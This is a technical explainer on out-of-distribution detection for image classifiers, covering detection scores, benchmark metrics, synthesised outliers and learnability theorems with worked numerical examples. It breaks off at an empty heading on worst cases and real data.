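# Out-of-distribution detection without distributional assumptions: synthesised outliers and the failure on near-distribution inputs

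## What out-of-distribution detection is and how it is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that fall outside what a machine-learning model learned to handle. Much of the work on it concerns image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. A classifier whose only classes are cat and dog will label a photograph of an airplane as one or the other, possibly with high confidence. An OOD detector runs alongside the classifier and should flag the airplane but let cats and dogs through. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data and belongs to one of the training classes. An OOD input comes from a different distribution, which in most of this literature means that it belongs to none of the training classes.

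*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the airplane example and traces the error to the training objective. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, a penalty averaged over labelled examples, all of which are cats or dogs. Two networks that agree on every cat and dog but disagree on every airplane have the same loss, so the objective favours neither. If the network happens to separate the two animals by a pointed shape near the top of the picture, an airplane's tail fin may have the same effect as an ear. Such training assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as training inputs, in which case the network's behaviour on airplanes is irrelevant. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-set assumption.

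Classifiers often assign high confidence to inputs unlike their training data. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that this problem affects ReLU networks in general. These networks are built from ReLU units, a standard component that replaces negative numbers with zero, and they compute piecewise linear functions. Far enough from the training data in almost any direction, one class's output therefore grows much larger than the others and confidence approaches 100%. (Pixel values are bounded, so real images cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data.) *VOS* (Du, Wang and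 colleagues, 2022) gives a less artificial example, in which a network trained to find objects in driving footage labelled a moose with high confidence.

### From logits to a score

A classifier with $K$ classes passes an input $x$ through a series of layers. Just before the last layer it has reduced the input to a vector $h(x)$, the features or embedding. The last layer turns this vector into $K$ numbers $f_1(x),\dots,f_K(x)$, one per class, which go by the name of logits. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

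$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f_j(x)}}$$

These sum to one whatever the input, which leaves no room for "none of the above".

A detector uses a score $S(x)$ and a threshold $\lambda$. It accepts an input as in-distribution (ID) if $S(x)\ge\lambda$ and flags it otherwise. Researchers usually set $\lambda$ using only ID data, so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. Post-hoc detectors compute their score from a trained classifier without changing how it is trained. Four post-hoc scores recur in the literature, written here so that a higher value always means "more in-distribution".

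Maximum softmax probability, the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed, is the confidence of the predicted class:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_k p_k(x)$$

Confidence-based detection works better than the noise result would suggest. OOD inputs often get high confidence, but ID inputs tend to get even higher confidence, and detection depends only on this difference.

The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses the logits before softmax normalises them. The energy is $E(x)=-T\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)/T}$, where $T$ is a scaling constant (the temperature) that one can simply set to 1, and the score is its negative:

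$$S_{\text{energy}}(x)=\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k(x)}$$

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of (2, 0) and of (12, 10) both give a top probability of 0.88, but the energy scores are about 2.1 and 12.1. Liu and colleagues show the same effect on a pair of real images. Their classifier gave confidences of 1.0 to a picture from its own test data and 0.99 to a picture of a house number, while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. OOD inputs thus tend to have higher energy. (The direction is easy to get wrong: the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* by Valdenegro-Toro (2026) have it reversed.)

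Liu and colleagues also argue that low energy corresponds to high probability density of the input. However, the ordinary classification loss does not by itself tie energy to density, because adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy but not the loss. Du and colleagues, who build on the score, state the relation only up to an unknown factor.

Mahalanobis distance works on the features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share, then measure how far the input lies from the nearest mean:

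$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x)=\max_c\,-(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to deviations in directions along which features vary a lot. This score assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, with the same covariance for every class. Lee and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. The converse does not hold, because features with many other distributions are also compatible with a softmax classifier.

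Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, put the Gaussian assumption to a standard statistical test of normality, and the features of each class failed it at the 5% level. Their own score drops the Gaussian. It scales each feature vector to length one, $z=h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert$, and measures the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example:

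$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x)=-\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert$$

Here $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest of the stored training vectors; Sun and colleagues used $k=50$ for a ten-class problem and $k=200$ for a hundred-class one. The method is non-parametric, meaning that it assumes no particular form for the density. Sun and colleagues describe it as free of distributional assumptions, which is fair if it refers to the shape of the ID features. But the method still relies, as they say of distance-based methods generally, on OOD inputs landing relatively far from the ID data. If the network maps the airplane into the middle of the cats, distances in that feature space can't be used to detect it.

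### The level set

Behind the scores stands a statistical idea of what a detector ought to estimate. Write $p_{\text{in}}$ for the probability density of ID data. Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, a method known as NPOS, define the OOD region as every point where this density is low:

$$\mathcal{L}=\{x : p_{\text{in}}(x)\le\beta\},\qquad \int_{\mathcal{L}}p_{\text{in}}(x)\,dx=0.05$$

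The second condition fixes $\beta$ by requiring the OOD region to contain 5% of the ID probability. The level set is the region's boundary, where the density equals $\beta$. If ID data were a single number with a standard normal distribution, $\beta$ would be about 0.058 and the OOD region would be everything beyond ±1.96. With two well-separated clusters, the sparse gap between them could also count as OOD.

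The definition fixes the rate of false alarms but not the rate of misses, which depends on where the OOD inputs fall. It also differs from the definition by class. A cat in a very odd pose may count as OOD because it lies in a region of low density, while a fox that lies where cats are common may count as in-distribution. Tao and colleagues state the definition for inputs but estimate the density on features, so the level set they obtain depends on what the network has learned to represent.

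### Kinds of shift, and the line between near and far

Test data can differ from training data in two ways. Semantic shift introduces new classes, such as the airplane. Covariate shift changes how inputs look but not their correct labels, so a blurred photo or a drawing of a dog still shows a dog. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the most widely cited common benchmark for the field, counts such pictures as in-distribution, and a detector that flags them makes an error. Valdenegro-Toro's notes, by contrast, treat dogs that look very different from the training dogs as OOD.

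Experimenters rarely collect new pictures for these tests. They take one existing image collection as ID data and others, with different classes, as OOD data. The collections that recur as ID data are these:

- CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 hold small colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 and 100 classes, each with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images.
- ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images, at much higher resolution.
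- ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-100 are subsets with 200 and 100 of those classes, for experiments that would cost too much on the whole.

Near-OOD inputs resemble the training data in content and style, and far-OOD inputs plainly do not. For the cat-and-dog network, a fox is near and a page of digits is far. Researchers agree on such clear cases but much less on how to separate near from far in general. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the first version of the benchmark, separates them by type of shift, so that near-OOD data differ from ID data only in their classes, while far-OOD data also look obviously different. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues separate them by content, counting other pictures of objects as near and digits, textures and scenes as far. For ImageNet, they found that a thousand varied classes made any division by meaning ambiguous, so they sorted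 the OOD collections by how well existing detectors performed on them.

That choice affects what the results can show. If detectors do worse on near-OOD data, that is a finding on CIFAR, but on ImageNet it follows in part from the sorting. The informative questions on ImageNet are how large the gap is and whether new methods narrow it. Genç et al. (2026) use the same benchmark in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* and describe near-OOD samples as "semantically or visually closer" to the ID classes, which covers both criteria.

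*Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) uses a more explicit measure of difficulty, borrowed from earlier work by Winkens and colleagues. The measure averages the probability that several classifiers, trained on the ID and OOD classes together, give each ID class on the OOD images, then takes the logarithm. Handwritten digits against pictures of clothing score about −7.2, which is below the cut-off of −6.5 and therefore counts as far. The measure is reproducible, but it also defines nearness by what classifiers confuse.

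Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* that "semantic shift" has no agreed definition, so some benchmarks are trivial and others contain OOD images that are practically undetectable. In their experiments, the choice of OOD data affected results more than the choice of detection method did.

### AUROC and FPR95

Two numbers summarise a detector's performance. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input gets a higher score than a random OOD input. Chance gives 50% and perfect separation 100%. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. Here are ten made-up scores, five for each kind of input:

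| Score | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | ID | ID | OOD | ID | ID | ID | OOD | OOD | OOD | OOD |

AUROC compares every ID score with every OOD score, which makes 25 pairs. The ID scores 0.99 and 0.97 are higher than all five OOD scores. The other three ID scores are below the OOD score of 0.96 but higher than the remaining four. The ID score is therefore higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 88%.

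The FPR95 threshold must accept at least 95% of ID inputs. With only five ID inputs, that means accepting all five, so the threshold is 0.62. One of the five OOD inputs scores above it, at 0.96, so FPR95 is 20%.

Suppose the lowest ID score had been 0.35. It would exceed only one OOD score, and AUROC would drop to 76%. The threshold would have to fall to 0.35, four of the five OOD inputs would pass, and FPR95 would rise to 80%. Having only ten scores exaggerates the effect, but FPR95 depends heavily on the least typical ID inputs, whereas AUROC averages over all ID inputs. A detector can be better than another on one metric and worse on the other. When Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on pictures of textures, replacing maximum softmax probability with energy improved FPR95 from 59.28% to 52.79% but worsened AUROC from 88.50% to 85.22%.

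Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how rare OOD inputs are in use. Suppose that 100 inputs in 10,000 are OOD and the detector has an FPR95 of 20%. It catches 80 of them but also flags 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs, so about six alarms in seven are false. Hendrycks and Gimpel raised this weakness of AUROC and also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the proportion of inputs that are OOD.

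FPR95 also refers to two different quantities. The definition above treats ID as the positive class. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) use this convention in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, as do the energy and nearest-neighbour papers, and it applies to the VOS and NPOS results. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class in OpenOOD v1.5, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. On the ten scores above, catching all five OOD inputs means flagging everything at or below 0.96, including three of the five ID inputs. This gives an FPR95 of 60%, compared with 20% under the other convention. AUROC is 88% either way, because swapping the classes and reversing the scores does not change any pairwise comparison. Comparisons between OpenOOD and the method papers should therefore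 use AUROC.

### Supplying the missing examples

All four scores take the classifier as they find it. A different approach is to change the training, so that the loss has something to say about inputs outside the known classes. Tao and colleagues write the aim as minimising a sum,

$$R_{\text{closed}}+\alpha R_{\text{open}}$$

where $R_{\text{closed}}$ is the usual classification loss, $R_{\text{open}}$ penalises failures to tell ID from OOD, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The difficulty is that $R_{\text{open}}$ needs OOD examples, and the training set contains none.

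One remedy is outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to be uncertain on auxiliary outliers, real images collected from outside the training classes. Du and colleagues object that a sufficiently diverse collection can be hard to obtain and that someone must remove any images that belong to the ID classes. Instead, they propose synthesising outliers in feature space, which has far fewer dimensions than pixel space. Their method, VOS, fits a Gaussian to each class, much as the Mahalanobis score does, and samples virtual outliers from the low-density edge of each Gaussian. NPOS also synthesises outliers in feature space, but it uses nearest-neighbour distances instead of fitted Gaussians, and in this sense it makes no distributional assumption.

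The artificial points constrain the network only where the method puts them, at the margins of the ID data. Whether foxes and airplanes fall there depends on those inputs and on the network's features, so it can't be determined from the ID data alone.

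## Theory: what can be proved without assumptions about the data

Learning theory studies when an algorithm is bound to succeed if it gets enough data. In ordinary classification, as long as the algorithm chooses from a family of functions that is not too rich, it will find one close to the best in the family given enough examples, whatever distribution the data come from. Theorists call such a guarantee distribution-free. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues conclude that the theory of OOD detection "is not distribution-free". A guarantee for OOD detection needs some assumption about how ID and OOD data relate, and that assumption cannot be derived from the training set.

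### The learning problem

In their setting a learner receives $n$ labelled examples from an ID distribution $D_{\text{in}}$ with $K$ classes. It returns a function $h$ that gives every input one of the $K$ class labels or the extra label "OOD". Test inputs then come from a mixture,

$$D=(1-\pi)D_{\text{in}}+\pi D_{\text{out}}$$

The learner knows neither the OOD distribution $D_{\text{out}}$ nor its share $\pi$. The risk $R_D(h)$ is the average loss of $h$ on the mixture, which in the simplest case is the proportion of wrong labels. OOD detection is learnable over a collection $\mathcal{D}$ of mixtures if some algorithm $A$ satisfies

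$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_D(A(S))-\inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}}R_D(h)\Big]\le\varepsilon(n)\quad\text{for every }D\in\mathcal{D}$$

Here $S$ is the training sample, $\mathcal{H}$ is the family of available functions (for instance, all settings of one network's weights), and $\varepsilon(n)$ falls to zero as $n$ grows. The learned function only has to perform nearly as well as the best function in $\mathcal{H}$, but the same bound must hold for every mixture in $\mathcal{D}$, including mixtures that share their ID data and differ only in the OOD part. Assumptions about the data restrict which mixtures $\mathcal{D}$ contains.

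Nothing in the training sample depends on $\pi$, so the learner has to return a function that does well for every $\pi$. When $\pi$ is near 0, only errors on ID inputs matter, and when it is near 1, only errors on OOD inputs. $\mathcal{H}$ must therefore contain a function that comes close to the lowest possible ID error and the lowest possible OOD error at the same time. Fang and colleagues write this necessary condition as

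$$\inf_h R_D(h)=(1-\pi)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h)+\pi\inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

and prove their impossibility theorems by constructing data that violate it.

### When ID and OOD data overlap

Suppose the ID and OOD distributions both put all their probability on a single input, such as a photograph too blurred to tell a dog from a fox. A function that accepts the photograph makes no ID errors, and one that flags it makes no OOD errors, but no function avoids both kinds of error. If $\pi$, the probability that a test input is OOD, is 0.9, accepting the photograph is wrong 90% of the time and flagging it is wrong 10% of the time. If $\pi$ is 0.1, these error rates swap. The training sample contains the photograph labelled "dog" in either case, so whichever function the learner returns, some value of $\pi$ makes it much worse than the best one available.

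The theorem for overlapping data shows that OOD detection is not learnable over the collection of all possible mixtures for any family $\mathcal{H}$ containing two functions that classify some input differently, one as OOD and the other as in-distribution. Any useful family of detectors contains such a pair.

AUROC does not depend on $\pi$, but the problem remains. Suppose the ID data consist of two pictures, $a$ and $b$, which occur equally often, and the OOD data consist of only $a$ or only $b$. If the OOD input is always $a$, the best score ranks $b$ above $a$. Half of the ID inputs score higher than the OOD input and the other half tie with it, which gives an AUROC of 75%. If the OOD input is always $b$, the same score gives 25%. A score that is equal for both pictures gives 50% in either case. The training data are the same in both cases, so no learner can guarantee more than 50%, even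 though each case has a score that achieves 75%.

Fang and colleagues note that some near-OOD tasks may have this kind of overlap, in which case their theorems would apply. They do not show that any particular benchmark has it.

### When ID and OOD data do not overlap

One might hope that detection becomes possible once no input can be both ID and OOD. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs that can occur under it, and the assumption is now that the supports of $D_{\text{in}}$ and $D_{\text{out}}$ are disjoint. Fang and colleagues prove that detection over all such mixtures is still not learnable if the family $\mathcal{H}$ meets these conditions:

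- It has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that $\mathcal{H}$ can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way.
- For every input, it contains a function that flags that input.
- There is no upper limit on how many inputs one of its functions can accept.

A finite VC dimension is normally good news, because it makes ordinary classification learnable. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have one.

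The proof chooses a set of inputs larger than the VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$, all accepted by a single function in $\mathcal{H}$. Because the set is this large, $\mathcal{H}$ cannot produce every division of it into ID and OOD. The proof picks a division that $\mathcal{H}$ cannot produce and uses the inputs on one side as ID data and those on the other as OOD data. Any one input on the OOD side could be the only OOD input, and $\mathcal{H}$ contains a function that flags it. A learner that succeeds in all these cases must end up accepting every input on the ID side and flagging every input on the OOD side, which no function in $\mathcal{H}$ does.

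The paper shows that when the supports are disjoint, some fully connected architecture makes detection learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. This result includes fully connected networks that use the maximum softmax or energy score. *How Out-of-Distribution Detection Learning Theory Enhances Transformer* (Zhou, Ge and colleagues, 2026) obtains the same criterion for transformers.

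Digital pictures technically satisfy the finiteness condition. A CIFAR picture consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are about $10^{7398}$ possible pictures. But Fang and colleagues also show that in the finite case with one ID class, $\mathcal{H}$ must contain nearly every way of dividing the possible inputs into ID and OOD, which no real network comes close to achieving.

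### Uniform and non-uniform learnability

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find these results too pessimistic because detectors work reasonably well on many benchmarks. They let the learner accept any set of inputs, so a poor family of functions can no longer cause the failure. They also distinguish between a stronger and a weaker guarantee.

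Detection is uniformly learnable if one sample size $N(\varepsilon,\delta)$ works for the entire collection: with that many examples, the error comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible with probability at least $1-\delta$. It is non-uniformly learnable if the learner always stops and reaches the same accuracy, but the number of examples may depend on the ID distribution, so that nobody can state a limit in advance. (Garov and Chaudhuri take $\pi$ as known. They show that this makes no difference when error-free detection is possible in principle, as it is with disjoint supports. With overlapping data it can help: a learner that knew $\pi$ would know what to do with the blurred photograph.)

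Their learner works by elimination. Given a sample $S$, it considers every pair of distributions in the collection that could have produced $S$, and accepts an input only if it lies outside the OOD support in all of them:

$$B(S)=\bigcap_{D\in\mathcal{D},\;S\subseteq\operatorname{supp}(D_{\text{in}})}\operatorname{supp}(D_{\text{out}})^{c}$$

The superscript $c$ marks the complement, everything outside the set. This learner never accepts an OOD input. Whether it is any use depends on how many ID inputs it rejects. If disjointness is the only assumption, it accepts nothing but the training examples, since any other input might be OOD. Stronger assumptions rule out more pairs and let it accept more. Garov and Chaudhuri obtain the following results, in some cases with a variant of this learner:

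| Assumption about ID and OOD data | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports more than a known distance $\tau$ apart | Yes | Yes, if the diameter of the ID support has a known bound |
| Disjoint supports, and a smooth ID or OOD density | Yes | Yes, if the diameter of the ID support has a known bound |
| Disjoint supports, convex ID support | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
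| Disjoint supports, convex ID support, ID data with a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions, even with bounded diameter |

The top row strengthens the result of Fang and colleagues, since it holds however rich the family of functions is and however many examples the learner may request. To see why, suppose the ID data are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and the learner stops after $M$ examples. We can cut a gap in the interval so narrow that $M$ examples would almost certainly have missed it, and put the only OOD input inside the gap. The learner's sample could then just as well have come from the intact interval. If the learner accepts the OOD input, it misses all OOD data. If it rejects inputs there, it must do so all along the interval, because the gap could be anywhere, and it then rejects ID inputs when there is no gap.

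Garov and Chaudhuri balance the two errors to show that every learner has an expected error of at least $\pi(1-\pi)$ on some pair of distributions. With $\pi=0.5$ this is 25%, although anyone who knew the supports would make no errors. The example also refutes a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever $\mathcal{H}$ is learnable in the ordinary sense and contains, for each mixture, a function that is nearly optimal on both ID and OOD inputs. In the example, $\mathcal{H}$ always contains such a function and has a VC dimension of only 1.

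Garov and Chaudhuri also prove a no-free-lunch theorem, named after the classical result that no learning algorithm does well on every problem. Take $3N$ inputs and let a random $2N$ of them be ID and the other $N$ OOD. A learner that draws $N$ examples sees at most $N$ of the ID inputs. The inputs it has not seen include all $N$ OOD inputs and at least $N$ ID inputs, with nothing to tell them apart. Accepting them all costs an error of $\pi$, and rejecting them all costs at least $(1-\pi)/2$. The expected error is therefore at least

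$$\min\left\{\pi,\tfrac{1-\pi}{2}\right\}$$

More examples do not help, because the construction works for every $N$. The theorem rules out uniform learnability for any collection that allows such divisions of arbitrarily many inputs.

### A gap between ID and OOD data

The problem becomes much easier when there is a gap between ID and OOD inputs. If every OOD input lies more than $\tau$ from every ID input, a learner can accept everything within $\tau$ of a training example and never accept an OOD input. The learner then needs only enough examples to cover the ID region. For a region of diameter at most $R$ in $d$ dimensions, Garov and Chaudhuri divide the space into fewer than $M=(2\sqrt{d}\,R/\tau)^d$ small cubes and show that about $(M/\varepsilon)\log(M/\varepsilon)$ examples suffice.

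$M$ grows very fast with the dimension. In two dimensions, with $\tau$ a tenth of $R$, $M$ is 800. In ten dimensions it is about $10^{11}$, even if $\tau$ is half of $R$. These are upper limits, and data confined to a thin part of the space need fewer examples. But networks typically compute features with hundreds of dimensions, so a guarantee of eventual success has little bearing on a training set of 50,000 pictures.

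Fang and colleagues use the gap to define far-OOD detection. They state that the nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues converges to the right answer in this case if the inputs come from a closed and bounded region and the ID classes are learnable. They have no comparable result for near-OOD detection and call its feasibility an open question.

Garov and Chaudhuri answer part of that question by replacing the gap with smoothness. They assume that a density $f$ is Hölder continuous,

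$$|f(x)-f(y)|\le C\,|x-y|^{\gamma}$$

with known constants $C$ and $\gamma$, so that it cannot change abruptly. Suppose the OOD density has this property. It is zero on the ID support, so it has to rise gradually from zero at the edge. In one dimension with $C=\gamma=1$, at most 0.5% of OOD inputs lie within 0.1 of a given edge of the ID data. A learner can then accept small neighbourhoods of the training examples at little risk. If it is the ID density that is smooth, it fades out towards the OOD region, and the learner can accept the regions where its estimate of the density is clearly above zero. These two learners are idealised versions of nearest-neighbour detection and of the level set.

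In both cases, smoothness keeps one kind of data sparse near the other. The theorem covers OOD data that extend right up to the ID data but become sparse as they approach, or that begin where the ID data have already become sparse. It doesn't cover dense OOD data right next to dense ID data, as could happen with foxes when the ID data are dogs.

Convexity is harder to assume for a classifier. A convex region contains the straight line between any two of its points, so a learner can accept everything that lies between training examples. With several classes, such as cats and dogs, this includes everything between the classes, even the sparse region that the level set could mark as OOD. Convexity alone is not enough even in two dimensions. If nearly all ID data lie on a circle and the rest inside it, the convex region spanned by any finite sample misses nearly all of the circle.

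All these distances also depend on whether they are measured between images or between features, and a gap between images does not guarantee a gap between their features. Verifying either gap requires OOD data.

### What training on outliers estimates

Training on outliers seems to avoid these difficulties, because the learner receives examples from outside the ID distribution. Zhou and colleagues draw this conclusion from the theory, and argue for penalising misclassified outliers during training and for generating synthetic outliers. We can work out what such training estimates, at least in the ideal case.

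Let $p$ be the density of ID data and $q$ the density of the training outliers. A classifier gives each input a probability $g(x)$ of being ID, and it trains on equal numbers of both kinds with the usual logarithmic loss:

$$L(g)=-\tfrac12\int\big[p(x)\log g(x)+q(x)\log(1-g(x))\big]\,dx$$

If $g$ can be any function, one can minimise the loss at each $x$ separately. Setting the derivative with respect to $g(x)$ to zero gives $p(x)/g(x)=q(x)/(1-g(x))$, and so

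$$g^*(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

The ranking of inputs depends only on the ratio $p/q$, so using $r$ outliers for every ID example, which replaces $q$ with $rq$, does not change it. Fang and colleagues prove that no score achieves a higher AUROC than this ranking at separating data with density $p$ from data with density $q$.

But $q$ is the density of the training outliers. If the OOD inputs met in use have a different density $q'$, the best ranking is by $p/q'$. The ID data do not determine $q'$, so choosing $q$ means making an assumption about the OOD inputs.

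A detector that uses only the ID density $p$ also implicitly chooses an outlier density $q$. Ranking inputs by $p$ is the same as ranking them by $p/q$ with a constant $q$, so the level set is the best possible detector for OOD inputs spread evenly over the space. The same analysis applies to virtual outliers, with features in place of inputs. NPOS makes no assumption about the form of $p$, but its sampling procedure still determines $q$.

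The derivation also assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any function. Where $p$ and $q$ are both close to zero, there are almost no training examples, so the output depends on how the network extrapolates.

Garov and Chaudhuri also note that, for overlapping data, combining the best detector with the best classifier may not give the best overall accuracy. Suppose that 40% of inputs are OOD, 30% belong to each of two ID classes, and all three groups have the same distribution. The best detector accepts every input, since 60% are ID, but the classifier then labels only 30% of all inputs correctly. Flagging every input as OOD would be correct for 40%.

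### A one-dimensional example

Let the ID data follow $N(0,1)$, the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the OOD data follow $N(\mu,1)$ with a positive mean $\mu$. The ratio of their densities is

$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}=\frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2}}=e^{\mu^2/2-\mu x}$$

It falls as $x$ grows, so the best score is simply $-x$. Its AUROC is the probability that a random OOD value $Y$ exceeds a random ID value $X$. The difference $Y-X$ follows $N(\mu,2)$, which gives

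$$A_{\text{best}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of $N(0,1)$.

Now suppose a detector knows the ID density perfectly but has no information about the OOD data. The ID density falls with distance from zero in either direction, so ranking by density means using the score $-|x|$. The OOD value gets the lower score when $Y^2>X^2$, or equivalently when $(Y-X)(Y+X)>0$. Both factors follow $N(\mu,2)$, and they are independent because $X$ and $Y$ have the same variance. Their product is positive if both are positive or both are negative:

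$$A_{\text{density}}=A_{\text{best}}^2+(1-A_{\text{best}})^2$$

For $\mu=2$, $A_{\text{best}}=\Phi(1.414)=0.921$ and $A_{\text{density}}=0.921^2+0.079^2$, which is about 0.86. For $\mu=0.5$, $A_{\text{best}}=\Phi(0.354)=0.638$ and $A_{\text{density}}=0.638^2+0.362^2$, or about 0.54.

The formula is equivalent to $A_{\text{density}}-\tfrac12=2\,(A_{\text{best}}-\tfrac12)^2$, so as the OOD data move closer, the density score loses its advantage over chance much faster than the best score does. In this example, overlap limits every detector to 0.64 on the near inputs. The density score's further drop to 0.54 comes from not knowing which side of the ID data the OOD inputs lie on.

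Training outliers can provide that information, but it may be wrong. If half come from $N(2,1)$ and half from $N(-2,1)$, then $q/p$ is proportional to $e^{2x}+e^{-2x}$. This grows with $|x|$, so the classifier learns the same ranking as the density score.

| Source of training outliers | AUROC against $N(2,1)$ | AUROC against $N(0.5,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $N(2,1)$ | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| $N(2,1)$ and $N(-2,1)$ equally | 0.86 | 0.54 |
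| $N(-2,1)$ | 0.08 | 0.36 |

Outliers on the correct side help even when they lie much further out than the OOD data. Outliers all around the ID data add nothing to a perfect knowledge of the density. (A real detector has to estimate the density, so they may still help it in practice.)

The density score gets worse as dimensions are added. Suppose the ID data are standard normal in 100 dimensions and the OOD data differ only by a shift of 2 along one of them. The best possible AUROC is still 0.92. Ranking by density is equivalent here to ranking by distance from the mean, and the squared distance is only 4 larger on average for OOD inputs. The difference in squared distance between a random OOD input and a random ID input has a standard deviation of about 20, so the density score's AUROC drops to about 0.58. Li and colleagues make a similar argument that, for trained networks, the best distance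 measure depends on the OOD data, so a detector that has only ID data cannot identify the dimensions that matter.

The density score can do worse than chance. If the OOD data have the same mean as the ID data but half the standard deviation, they concentrate where ID density is highest, and AUROC is about 0.30. Some generative models of images show the same reversal, assigning higher density to OOD images than to ID ones.

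### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh raise another objection to ranking by density in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2021). Density is probability per unit of length or volume, so it changes when the units do. Suppose one describes each input by $y=g(x)$ instead of $x$, where $g$ is smooth and invertible, so that no information disappears. The density becomes

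$$p_Y(y)=\frac{p_X(x)}{|g'(x)|}$$

Stretching a region lowers the density there, and compressing it raises the density.

If the ID data again follow $N(0,1)$ and $g=\Phi$, the new variable $y$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Every input, ID or OOD, then has the same density, so ranking by density gives an AUROC of 0.5. If instead $g'(x)=p_X(x)^2$, the density of $y$ is $1/p_X(x)$, which reverses the ranking by $p_X(x)$. AUROC against $N(2,1)$ is then 0.14, compared with 0.86 when the detector uses the density of $x$, although the inputs are the same and both densities are exact.

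The ratio $p/q$ does not have this problem, because the factor $|g'(x)|$ divides both densities and cancels. The objection restates the point that ranking by density assumes evenly spread OOD data, since data spread evenly in $x$ are not spread evenly in $y$.

For detectors that work on features, the trained network determines the coordinates in which density is measured. Training rewards separating the ID classes from each other, which gives no reason to expect that low density in those coordinates means an input is OOD. Nearest-neighbour distances also depend on how the features are scaled. The map from images to features is generally not invertible, so it can remove differences between inputs as well as rescale them.

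### Conformal p-values

One guarantee does hold whatever the shape of the distributions. Set aside $n$ ID inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ that play no part in training, and compute their scores. For a new input $x$, the conformal p-value is

$$p_{\text{conf}}(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i:S(x_i)\le S(x)\}}{n+1}$$

where $\#$ counts the inputs that meet the condition. The detector flags $x$ if this value is at most some chosen level $a$. Suppose the new input is ID and exchangeable with the others, meaning that every ordering of the $n+1$ inputs is equally likely. Then its score is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ scores, and the detector flags it with probability at most $a$. With $n=99$ and $a=5\%$, for example, the detector flags an input if its score is among the five lowest of the hundred.

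This guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets (the inputs set aside). The actual false-alarm rate varies from one set to another, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points for sets of 99 inputs and about 0.7 points for sets of 999.

The argument does not use OOD data, so it implies nothing about the detection rate. It holds for any score, even a random number. In the example above, with a large calibration set and $a=5\%$, the score $-|x|$ flags 52% of inputs from $N(2,1)$ and 8% of those from $N(0.5,1)$. The best score, $-x$, flags 64% and 13%. The opposite score, $x$, has the same guarantee but flags about 0.01% of inputs from $N(2,1)$.

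Exchangeability is itself an assumption about the data, though only about the ID data. Covariate shift violates it. If a camera lens gets dirty, photos of ordinary dogs may receive lower scores than the dog photos in the calibration set, and the false-alarm rate can rise well above $a$.

### Worst cases and real data

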